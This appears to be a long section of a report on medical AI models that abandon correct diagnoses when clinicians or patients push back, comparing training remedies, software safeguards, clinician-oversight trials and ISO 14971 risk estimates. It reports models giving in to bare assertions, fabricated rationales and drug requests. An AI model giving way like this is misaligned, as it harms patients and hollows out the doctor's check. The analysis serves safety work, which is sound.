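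The retrained Llama also kept many of its wrong answers after being corrected. When it was wrong and a user gave it valid clinical evidence, it adopted the right answer in 59.69% of cases. Xiao and colleagues give no figure for the original Llama, so we can't tell how much the training contributed to these failures. They do compare the method with two others that teach a model to accept good arguments as well as resist bad ones.

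| Training method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 38.6% | 78.4% |
| Training on dialogues with pressure | 0.2% | 59.7% |

### Why firmness makes correction harder

Suppose a model changes its answer whenever an objection seems convincing enough. Raising that threshold blocks more bad objections, but also valid ones that the model finds only moderately convincing. The tool can reject more bad objections and accept more valid ones only if it gets better at telling them apart or receives information that helps it do so. In the GPT-5 family, more reasoning seems mostly to have raised the threshold.

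Training a model only on dialogues where the user is wrong can teach it never to change its answer. Keeping the first answer is right in every example, and that rule is easier to learn than judging each objection.

An experiment on the retrained Llama's internal activity supports this explanation. Xiao and colleagues averaged the difference between its activity and the original model's across ten examples, then added that average to the original model's activity as it answered. On one question set, the share of correct answers the original model kept rose from 0% to 24.6%. The added signal was the same for every patient, so part of the firmness was a general tendency and not a judgment about the case. The retrained model kept 99.8%, so retraining must have taught it more than this signal.

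In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) studied this trade-off with trivia questions. They had two models debate each question and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored a reply higher if it led to more correct answers later in the debate, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The training used equal numbers of examples that called for resisting persuasion and for accepting it.

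They also trained models only to resist. When a user asked one of these, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, whether it was sure, its average accuracy barely changed, from 43.87% to 43.47%. But the original model had started at 73.10%, so the resist-only training had made first answers much less accurate in at least some of its three runs. The original model fell to 40.10% after the challenge, while the balanced version went from 73.17% to 73.40%. A maker who looked only at the change after a challenge would have rated the resist-only and balanced models about equally.

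Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.87% to 63.88% on a test in which half the questions required keeping the original answer and half required changing it. A model that always kept its answer would score about 50%, so the gain is real, but the trained models are still far from reliable. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained model changed its answer when it assigned a high probability to the alternative and a low probability to its own answer. This is sensible, but a fabricated rationale can still mislead the model by making the wrong answer seem likely.

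*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) similarly trains a model by rewarding it for refuting misinformation and for affirming valid appeals over three turns. In the medical comparison by Xiao and colleagues, though, the model trained with this method accepted nearly every valid correction but abandoned nearly nine in ten of its correct answers. Training on both kinds of example does not guarantee that a model will both resist misinformation and accept valid corrections, especially if it faces stronger pressure in use than in training.

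The gap between the two rates is 9 percentage points for that method, 40 for persuasion-balanced training and nearly 60 for training on dialogues with pressure. By this measure, the firmest model was also the best at telling valid corrections from pressure. However, it had been trained on the same kinds of pressure that the test used, which may have given it an advantage. The valid corrections also contained clinical evidence, while most of the pressure did not. A model could therefore do well by changing its answer whenever a message appears to contain evidence, without checking whether that evidence is true.

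### Getting the model's answer first

The software can give the model the patient's findings and store its first list of diagnoses before showing it the doctor's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily. They did not test it as a remedy, but the opinion can't influence a list that the model produced before reading it.

The second answer has no such protection. GPT-4o abandoned 97.0% of its correct diagnoses when clinicians disputed them. Telling a model to work independently also protects much less than withholding the clinician's opinion, since models in Lopez and colleagues' study copied from the clinician's list despite that instruction.

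Withholding the doctor's opinion is hard because doctors mix findings and opinions in one note. The software could delete "likely reflux" from "58M, chest pain, likely reflux", but "looks unwell" is also a judgment, and the tool needs it. "Known reflux" in an older note might be a confirmed condition or a copied guess. A program that separates opinions from findings will remove some findings and leave in some opinions, so the maker must test it as part of the tool. The first list also loses the benefit of a good doctor's ideas, though running the model again with the full note would recover some of it.

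The software should store the first list of diagnoses outside the conversation, where no message can alter it, and show it beside any later version. If the doctor's objection moves dissection from first place to fourth, the screen could show that the ranking changed and that nobody entered a new finding. The notice only helps if busy doctors read and use it, which is a question about human checking.

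Showing the model both diagnoses when it reconsiders may help too. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini reached 82.9% accuracy when the advice named both the right diagnosis and a wrong one, compared with 59.4% when it named only the wrong one. In the emergency tool, the software would name the tool's own first answer, which should help when that answer is right but could entrench it when it is wrong.

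The way the software presents several clinicians' opinions can also affect a model's accuracy. When one of five clinicians supported the right diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 46.0% of cases after reading a summary of the votes and in 63.8% after reading five separate statements. The format made almost no difference for GPT-5-mini.

Allowing a model to give no diagnosis is a weak safeguard. Fang and colleagues allowed this throughout, but after wrong advice from clinicians, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and withdrew only 43 without offering another diagnosis.

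### Requiring a new fact or a verified guideline

The maker can also restrict when the tool changes its ranking. Before moving a diagnosis down the list, the tool would have to cite a finding that is new or that it had overlooked, and the software would check that the finding is in the record or that the doctor has just entered it. Without such a finding, the tool would keep its ranking and note that the doctor disagrees. This should prevent bare assertions, repeated objections and appeals to seniority from changing the ranking, since they add no facts about the patient. These studies did not test such a rule, so its effect on either rate is unknown.

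The rule has a drawback when an experienced doctor senses that something is wrong but can't yet say what. Recording the disagreement without changing the ranking is a fair compromise, because the doctor can still act on the suspicion. The rule also wouldn't stop wrong arguments that cite real findings, like those the clinicians used in Lopez and colleagues' study, and it can't detect false findings that someone has typed in.

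A guideline is useful only if the software retrieves it. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the unverified guideline claim was itself persuasive, and it protected right answers only because the researchers had attached it to those answers. When one physician named a wrong answer, the claim also raised GPT-4o's stated confidence from 87.9 to 91.8.

The emergency tool should therefore treat "guidelines support reflux here" as an unverified statement until it finds the passage in a trusted library. It should then show the doctor the passage, its date and which patients it covers. Retrieval may find the wrong passage, and even the right one may not settle the argument. Guidelines are also more likely to settle which test a patient needs than which disease the patient has.

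For the emergency tool, the best starting point is to get the model's answer first, keep it visible and require a stated finding before any change. Hospitals and makers can do this without access to the model's training, and the doctor can always see what the tool suggested on its own. The next step is to choose instructions and reasoning settings by measuring both rates on the department's own notes. Retraining has the largest measured effect on firmness, but a maker should use it only if the training and test cases include many valid corrections.

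| Remedy | Gain | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore users' opinions | Unsafe agreement fell from 58.0% to 43.9% | May block valid corrections; not measured | 77.8% of conversations still had an unsafe reply |
| Role description that puts evidence first | GPT-4o's correct-to-wrong rate fell from 58.5% to 7.2% | Effect on valid corrections not measured | Llama 3.1 8B still lost 92.0% of right answers |
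| Stating the clinician's uncertainty | Restored right diagnoses to the list and kept the benefit of expert input | May be untrue; effect on argued corrections not measured | Little help with first place or potentially fatal steps |
| Majority filter over 20 runs | Repeated fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3% | Removed 20.5% of helpful steps; about 20 times the computing | Passes errors that the model makes in most runs |
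| More reasoning, GPT-5 family | Right answers kept rose from 54.3% to 93.8% | Valid corrections accepted fell from 86.4% to 26.3% | No consistent benefit in other families |
| Training on dialogues with pressure, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct-to-wrong rate fell from 98.45% to 0.16% | 40.3% of errors remained after valid evidence | Weaker protection on general knowledge questions |
| Persuasion-balanced training, Llama 3.1 8B | Accepted 78.4% of valid corrections | Less firm than training on pressure alone | Lost 38.6% of right answers |
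| Model answers first, and the answer stays visible | Keeps the current doctor's opinion out of the first list | First list loses the benefit of expert input | Later arguments can still change the second answer |
| New fact or verified guideline before a change | Should stop bare assertions and appeals to rank; not tested | Gives no weight to a doctor's unexplained concern | False findings and wrong arguments from real findings |

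## Deciding how far to rely on clinician oversight

The third claim in the safety case is that doctors catch enough of the errors that remain. Makers often put this more simply, saying the tool is safe because a clinician makes the final decision. Trials give the claim some support when the doctor and the tool start from different views, but much less when the tool's mistake is to repeat the doctor's own opinion.

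### Trials of wrong advice

Clinicians' reliance on wrong advice is older than language models. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system. Two of the eight pieces of advice were wrong, and wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Among radiologists, 27.5% got both of those diagnoses wrong, as did 41.7% of internal and emergency medicine doctors. The study had no group without advice, so some of them might have made the same errors anyway.

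Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

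*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

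These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the doctors did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Making the advice optional did not prevent the harm, since about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. But every doctor in the trial had access to the model, so the results can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

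### Trials in which assistance helped

Access to a model does not reliably improve clinicians' decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

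Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a study of 227 radiologists described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, AI assistance did not improve performance on average, although the AI outperformed most of the radiologists. The researchers attributed this to doctors giving too little weight to the AI's output.

Later trials with a more structured exchange did find gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with theirs and criticize both. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85%. Those who recorded their own answers first scored 75% on those answers, the trial's baseline, and 82% after consulting the model. Some of their gain may reflect a second look. Consulting the model raised their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

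Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to the consultation. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the tool. At least one author is affiliated with the tool's maker.

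The format of the advice may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without the model. A ranked list of five diagnoses, which is close to what the emergency tool produces, did not significantly improve accuracy. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of assessments, compared with 30% when a wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning. These figures rest on very few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong in only seven with the list and four with the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning also had no advantage in cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

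Physicians' average accuracy can improve with a model's help even if they often fail to catch its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then read a model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

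The physicians also rated whether each source supported the model's answer. When they found no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in 8 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Still, the results are a reason for caution about any rule that relies on doctors to check the basis of a recommendation, including the US condition on independent review.

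Doctors working with the model scored no higher than the model alone in the trials by Goh, Everett and Chanda, so these trials are poor evidence for treating the doctor as the main safeguard. Doctors may still add something in practice, because the trials used written cases, which leave out what a doctor learns at the bedside.

Results from real care are a little more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, so the doctors were probably not copying its text on a large scale. But the comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

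### When the doctor has persuaded the tool

Most of this evidence concerns doctors who may notice that the tool's answer differs from their own. Once a doctor has got the tool to change its answer to match theirs, there is no difference to notice, and the doctor may even treat the matching answer as a second opinion.

The value of the tool's agreement with a doctor depends on its likelihood ratio, the chance that the tool agrees when the doctor is right divided by the chance that it agrees when the doctor is wrong. A ratio of 1 means that agreement carries no information. When clinicians argued with GPT-4o in an experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the model adopted 100.0% of correct diagnoses and 97.0% of wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 1.000/0.970, or about 1.03.

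Suppose the emergency tool ranks dissection first, the doctor favors reflux, and doctors are right in 70% of such disagreements. The odds that the doctor is right are 70/30, or 2.33. If the tool then switches to reflux under pressure from the doctor, multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.03 raises the odds to 2.40, which is a probability of 70.6%. The tool's agreement should therefore barely affect the doctor's confidence.

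The same calculation for two versions of GPT-5 gives different results.

| Model | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Chance the doctor is right if the tool gives way | Chance the doctor is right if the tool does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.03 | 70.6% | Near zero, but this almost never happens |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 1.9 | 82% | 37% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.2 | 91% | 65% |

Agreement from GPT-5 with reasoning is much stronger evidence that the doctor is right. But that model accepted only about a quarter of valid corrections, so a doctor will seldom get its agreement, and its refusal to change an answer is weak evidence that the doctor is wrong.

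Each ratio compares two rates from different sets of cases, those the model first got wrong and those it first got right. The cases it got wrong are probably harder, so the ratio partly reflects the difficulty of the cases and not only the arguments. The calculation also leaves out disagreements in which the doctor and the tool are both wrong. Even allowing for these problems, GPT-4o's agreement isn't useful, because it changed its answer almost every time in both sets.

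A doctor's opinion can have the same effect before any argument starts. Everett and colleagues found that when doctors pasted their answers in with the case, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the model had not seen any doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor working on the same case only 3% of the time. Each group had only 29 cases, but the difference is large.

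A doctor and a model can make the same mistake without any persuasion, because some cases mislead both. Cusacovich and colleagues ran their assistant in the background during the unassisted consultations. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who never saw it still gave a matching diagnosis first in 19 of 47 consultations. Doctors who could see the suggestion did so in 29 of 51, an increase that was not statistically significant. The assistant also received only the answers to questions the doctor chose to ask, so if a doctor never asked about pain spreading to the back, the assistant would have lacked that fact.

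In the running example, mistaken opinions in the notes turn a correct suggestion into a wrong one for 80 patients a month. In all 80 cases, the doctor starts with the wrong answer, so doctors may miss nearly all of these errors. Applying the 64.6% from Chanda's study would predict that they catch 52 and miss only 28, but that figure describes physicians who had already reached the right answer. The maker's safety case needs a separate catch rate for errors that began as the doctor's own opinion.

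### How readily doctors give way

Doctors also yield to pressure, and the best evidence comes from actors who pose as real patients at clinics. *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005) describes a randomized trial of 298 such visits in the United States. Some actors described major depression and others an adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood after a difficult event. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that among actors who described an adjustment disorder, about 55% of those who asked for the antidepressant Paxil by name received an antidepressant, compared with 10% of those who made no request.

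Doctors were not always wrong to give way. NIMH, the US mental health research institute, reports that doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis in 88% of depression visits when the actor asked for medication and in 65% when the actor did not. The request may have prompted doctors to consider a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed.

The effect of a patient's request depends heavily on the drug. In *Do private providers give patients what they demand*, Kwan, Boone and colleagues (2022) sent actors to 200 private clinics in Kenya to describe a child with watery diarrhea. Asking for albendazole, a deworming drug the child did not need, raised the share of clinics that supplied it from 3% to 34%. Asking for amoxicillin, an antibiotic the child also did not need, had no significant effect.

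Colleagues' opinions influence doctors too. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a trial in which specialists (149, according to UCLA Health) read skin biopsies in two phases, with or without an earlier doctor's diagnosis. Healio (2022) reports that specialists who saw a less severe earlier diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to give a less severe one themselves, and that a more severe earlier diagnosis had a slightly larger effect in the other direction. The earlier diagnosis led some specialists away from a correct answer.

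Few of the clinicians noticed that an earlier diagnosis had influenced them. According to AJMC, 31% of those who said it had not affected them showed signs of its influence. A hospital therefore can't measure the emergency tool's influence on its doctors by asking them.

Rank can sway clinicians even more. In an experiment published by Charles Hofling and colleagues in 1966, an unknown doctor telephoned hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it, and a researcher stopped them. The study is old and concerns nurses obeying a doctor, so it is only indirect evidence about a resident today who disagrees with a consultant.

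None of these figures can be compared directly with the rates for models. The antidepressant trial, for example, measured one request during a real visit, while the simulated patients in Peng and colleagues' study kept asking through ten exchanges. A fair comparison would give doctors and models the same notes, objections and number of rounds, and record a first answer from each. It would include valid corrections as well as mistaken objections, use doctors like those who will work with the tool, and have scorers who don't know which answers came from a model.

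Some existing methods come close to testing physicians and models on the same attempts to change their answers. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* showed doctors videos of actors playing patients with back and leg pain. Half of the patients asked for oxycodone by name, and the others asked only for help with the pain. A tester could give a model the transcripts of these videos. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gave physicians and models the same altered cases, but the alterations changed how the patient presented and did not add arguments. On the unaltered cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on average, but the physicians came closer to keeping both harmful advice and unnecessary care low.

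Even if models changed their answers under pressure no more than doctors do, the tool would still be a weak check on a doctor, because a hospital that wants a second opinion needs one that the first doesn't determine.

### Oversight designs and what each can catch

Doctors who write down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's answer can compare the two, and a reviewer can later tell whose idea a diagnosis was. This helps with errors that conflict with the doctor's view, though Chanda's physicians also answered first and still abandoned 23 correct answers. Recording a judgment first can't catch the doctor's own mistake, and it can make matters worse if the tool reads that judgment before giving its first answer, as the tool in Everett's trial did.

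Having doctors answer before they see the model's answer may also make their decisions worse. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. But the trial used six cases and a model that was usually right, and showing doctors the model's answer first may be dangerous when the model is weak.

A second clinician can catch a mistake that the doctor and the tool share, but must see only the patient's findings, not the doctor's diagnosis, the argument with the tool or its revised list. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that the researchers who ran the biopsy trial recommend this kind of blinding when the goal is an independent diagnosis. It may be unpopular, since 85% of their participants preferred to see the earlier diagnosis.

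A blinded reader can still be wrong. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of arranging second opinions on 240 skin lesions. Errors were least common when every reader was a specialist and every lesion got a second opinion, but no strategy greatly reduced errors on the earliest melanomas. An emergency department would need readers with relevant experience but could not afford them for every patient.

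**Showing when and why the tool changed its answer.** If a notice shows that the ranking changed without a new finding, the doctor can see that the tool's agreement is weak evidence. These trials did not test such a notice. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it containing planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

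The emergency tool could use a similar light, but the other models would have to rate the case without seeing the doctor's opinion, which could sway them too.

Showing why the answer changed is riskier than showing when it changed, because a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. The notice should therefore state what the software can verify, such as the time of the change and the findings entered since the last answer, and leave out the model's justification.

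The hospital can require a senior doctor's review before anyone discharges a patient for whom the tool suggested a potentially fatal condition, such as dissection. If the software uses the tool's latest list to decide whether a review is needed, a doctor who persuades the tool to drop the condition also cancels the review. The software should use the tool's stored first list instead. Even then, the rule misses any condition that never appeared on that list.

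Pranav Rajpurkar, who presented the study of 227 radiologists, suggested showing AI assistance only when clinicians are unsure. That could reduce needless interference, but it would weaken the protection, because a doctor who is wrongly confident that a patient has reflux would never see the AI's suggestion of dissection.

| Design | What it can catch | What it misses | Evidence on benefit or cost |
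|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment first | Tool errors that conflict with the doctor's view | The doctor's own mistakes | 57 seconds more per case than seeing the tool first; not statistically significant |
| Second reader who has not seen the exchange | Mistakes that the doctor and the tool share | Cases that mislead both readers | Errors fell with specialist readers; takes another clinician's time |
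| Notice of a changed answer | Changes that follow no new finding | Opinions already in the first note | Not tested directly; a related warning raised scores by 7.6 points |
| Escalation based on the first list | Dangerous diagnoses that the doctor has dismissed | Conditions missing from the first list | Not tested in these trials; cost depends on how often it triggers |

For the emergency tool, the most useful combination is to store the first list, escalate when the doctor's plan does not address a potentially fatal condition on it, and have a blinded reader review those cases. If 1% of the 10,000 monthly consultations were escalated and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 17 hours of clinicians' time a month. That is probably manageable, but a review is of little use if it arrives after the patient has gone home.

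### Time and skill

Using the tool can add time even without extra checks. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, assistance lengthened the average consultation by 35 seconds, or 10.7%. At 10,000 consultations a month, that would add about 97 hours. In Goh's trial, physicians were slightly but not significantly faster with the model. *AI Consilium* cites a later trial by the same group in which physicians managing patients' treatment scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer. If a department adopts the tool without allowing for the extra time, doctors may make it up by checking less.

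Oversight also depends on doctors keeping the skill to notice errors. In the trials described here, each doctor used a tool for a few hours at most, so the trials could not detect a gradual loss of skill. The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 paper in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from diagnosing chest pain. A hospital could check for a similar loss by having its emergency doctors diagnose a set of cases before the tool arrives and a comparable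 set, without using the tool, each year afterwards.

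## Setting limits and comparing with medical device standards

A correct-to-wrong rate of 5% may be tolerable in a tool that suggests causes of back pain but not in one that helps decide who gets an urgent scan. To judge a measured rate, the maker has to estimate how many patients the errors would hurt and how badly, then compare the estimate with a limit it set beforehand. Medical device makers already work this way under ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management. The current edition is ISO (2019), which the organization reviewed and confirmed in 2025.

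### The emergency tool under ISO 14971

The standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The maker estimates each risk, compares it with criteria for acceptability, adds controls where necessary and then judges the remaining, or residual, risk.

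For the patient with tearing chest pain, the maker's risk file might contain this entry.

| Element | Entry for the emergency tool |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A mistaken opinion displaces a correct diagnosis in the tool's list |
| Sequence of events | The doctor writes "likely reflux"; the tool drops dissection; the doctor takes this as agreement, orders no scan and sends the patient home |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with a torn aorta is at home without treatment |
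| Harm and severity | The aorta ruptures; fatal |
| Probability | The chance that the whole sequence happens, multiplied by the chance that it then causes the harm |
| Control | The software stores a list made before the model reads the opinion, and escalates if the doctor's plan ignores a potentially fatal condition on it |
| Residual risk | The stored list also lacks dissection, or the review comes too late |

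A persuasion test measures only the step in this sequence where the tool drops dissection. The maker needs other evidence for the other steps.

ISO 14971 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the maker did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behavior. The risk management file should include the case of a doctor who keeps insisting until the tool agrees, even if the instructions forbid it. Under the standard, manufacturers should prioritize safer design, then protective features, then warnings. An instruction in the manual for doctors to leave their opinions out of the note would therefore be the weakest control.

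The standard requires the maker to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. In June, ISO (2026) published a companion document, ISO/TS 24971-2, with more detailed guidance on machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF, a testing and consulting organization, calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), because these models fit the document's own definition of machine learning. NSF adds that the document names hazards such as overtrust but rarely explains how to measure them or what level is unacceptable.

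One rule in the final draft from ISO (2026) is still worth borrowing, which is that makers should set their acceptance criteria at the start of development so that test results can't influence them. The draft also separates these criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. For the emergency tool, "a correct-to-wrong rate below 5%" would be an acceptance criterion, and "no more than one serious harm a year from this hazard" would be a criterion for acceptable risk. The maker has to show that meeting the acceptance criterion would also meet the risk criterion.

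### From changed answers to harmed patients

The table shows that connection for the running example. Every figure in it is assumed except the 31%, which comes from an experiment on exam questions.

| Step | Basis | At a 5% rate | At a 31% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations a month | Invented | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The doctor's stated view is wrong | Assumed to be 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The tool alone would be right | Assumed to be 80% of those | 800 | 800 |
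| The tool gives up the right diagnosis | 5% is invented; 31% is GPT-4o's rate with fabricated rationales | 40 | 248 |
| The doctor would have heeded it | Assumed to be half | 20 | 124 |
| Heeding it would have prevented serious harm | Assumed to be 5% of those | 1 | 6.2 |

The two columns come to about 1 and 6 patients a month, or 12 and 74 a year. The sixfold ratio is more reliable than either estimate, because the other assumptions affect both equally.

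The estimated harm depends most on which experiment supplies the rate of overturned answers. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a bare opinion overturned only 1.2% of GPT-4o's right answers, which would mean about one serious harm every four months. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, clinicians who gave reasons overturned 97.0%, which would mean 19 serious harms a month. The maker therefore needs to measure the rate using its own doctors' notes, with opinions given with and without reasons as often as those doctors give them.

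The assumption that half the doctors would listen to the tool has some support. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected about half of their wrong answers after reading a model's answer. But those physicians had not been arguing with the model. A doctor who has just argued for reflux is probably less willing to listen. If so, keeping the tool's answer unchanged would have helped fewer patients, and the loss is smaller.

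The 80% figure assumes that the tool is as accurate when the doctor is wrong as it is otherwise. If difficult cases mislead both the doctor and the tool, and the tool would be right in only 500 of the 1,000, the results fall to about 0.6 and 3.9 serious harms a month. The calculation also assumes that no nurse, radiologist or later doctor catches the mistake. There is no good general source for the final 5%, so clinicians should estimate it from the department's past cases.

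### Lost safeguards and new harms

In all 248 cases, the doctor was wrong before the tool answered, so the patient would usually have been in the same position without it. Each case is a lost safeguard because the tool failed to prevent a harm.

The same numbers also show the tool's benefit. If it never abandoned a correct answer, doctors would heed 400 corrections a month and avoid 20 serious harms. If it abandoned correct answers at a 5% rate, it would prevent 19, and at a 31% rate, about 14. By this count, even the tool with the 31% rate is better than no tool. But the count leaves out doctors who start with the right diagnosis and abandon it because the tool is wrong, so it does not measure the tool's net benefit.

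A new harm is one that would not have happened without the tool. Suppose an online service lets a model issue prescriptions with no clinician involved, and 800 patients a month ask for a drug they don't need. If the model gives way to 31% of them, 248 patients get the drug. The calculation has one step fewer than before because no doctor decides whether to follow the model's advice. If the drug seriously harms 5% of these patients, the same figure as before, about 12 are seriously harmed each month, twice as many as in the emergency department. All of these are new harms, except those to patients who would otherwise have persuaded a human doctor. Some probably would have, as the actors who asked for antidepressants did.

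The 31% rate is plausible for such a service because it falls between the rates at which Peng and colleagues' simulated doctors gave in to requests for opioids and for antibiotics.

A tool that gives in to a doctor fails as a safeguard, and it can also cause new harm if its agreement reassures the doctor. Suppose that in 10% of the 248 cases, a doctor without the tool would have ordered a scan or asked a colleague, but the tool's agreement stopped them. That would affect about 25 patients and add 1.2 serious harms a month. The hospital could cause the same problem by dropping a second reader because it now has the tool. The maker therefore can't claim that a persuadable tool is no worse than none without comparing doctors who use it with doctors who have no model.

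The risk file should list lost safeguards and new harms separately, because a lost safeguard mostly lowers the tool's benefit, while a new harm adds to its risk. Under ISO 14971, the maker weighs residual risk against benefit when it cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level. If the maker advertises that the tool catches missed diagnoses, it should count only the ones the tool still reports after a doctor disagrees.

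### Why one percentage is not enough

In the example, 5% of heeded corrections prevent serious harm. Suppose this is because 40 of the 800 patients have a condition like dissection, where a missed diagnosis always does serious harm, and the other 760 have less dangerous conditions. A tool with a 5% correct-to-wrong rate abandons 40 correct diagnoses, but the same rate can lead to different amounts of serious harm depending on which patients are affected. If the errors are spread evenly, two of them involve patients with the dangerous conditions, and one patient is seriously harmed. That number rises to 20 if all 40 errors involve those patients and falls to zero if none do.

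Errors could well concentrate in dangerous cases. Many life-threatening conditions are rarer than the harmless ones they resemble, and in Ping and colleagues' tests, models gave in most often to false claims about how common a disease is. Labeling a case as high-risk doesn't seem to make a model more careful. When Zhu and colleagues described the physician as having a perfect record, GPT-4o gave up 14.0% to 15.6% of its right answers in high-risk cases and 13.6% to 14.5% in low-risk ones.

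A regulator can set limits that vary with the danger, as US rules do for continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) includes these limits for adults.

| Sensor reading | Close to the blood value | Not far from the blood value | Error that must never appear in the study |
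|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL | Blood value above 180 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | None set |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | Blood value below 70 mg/dL |

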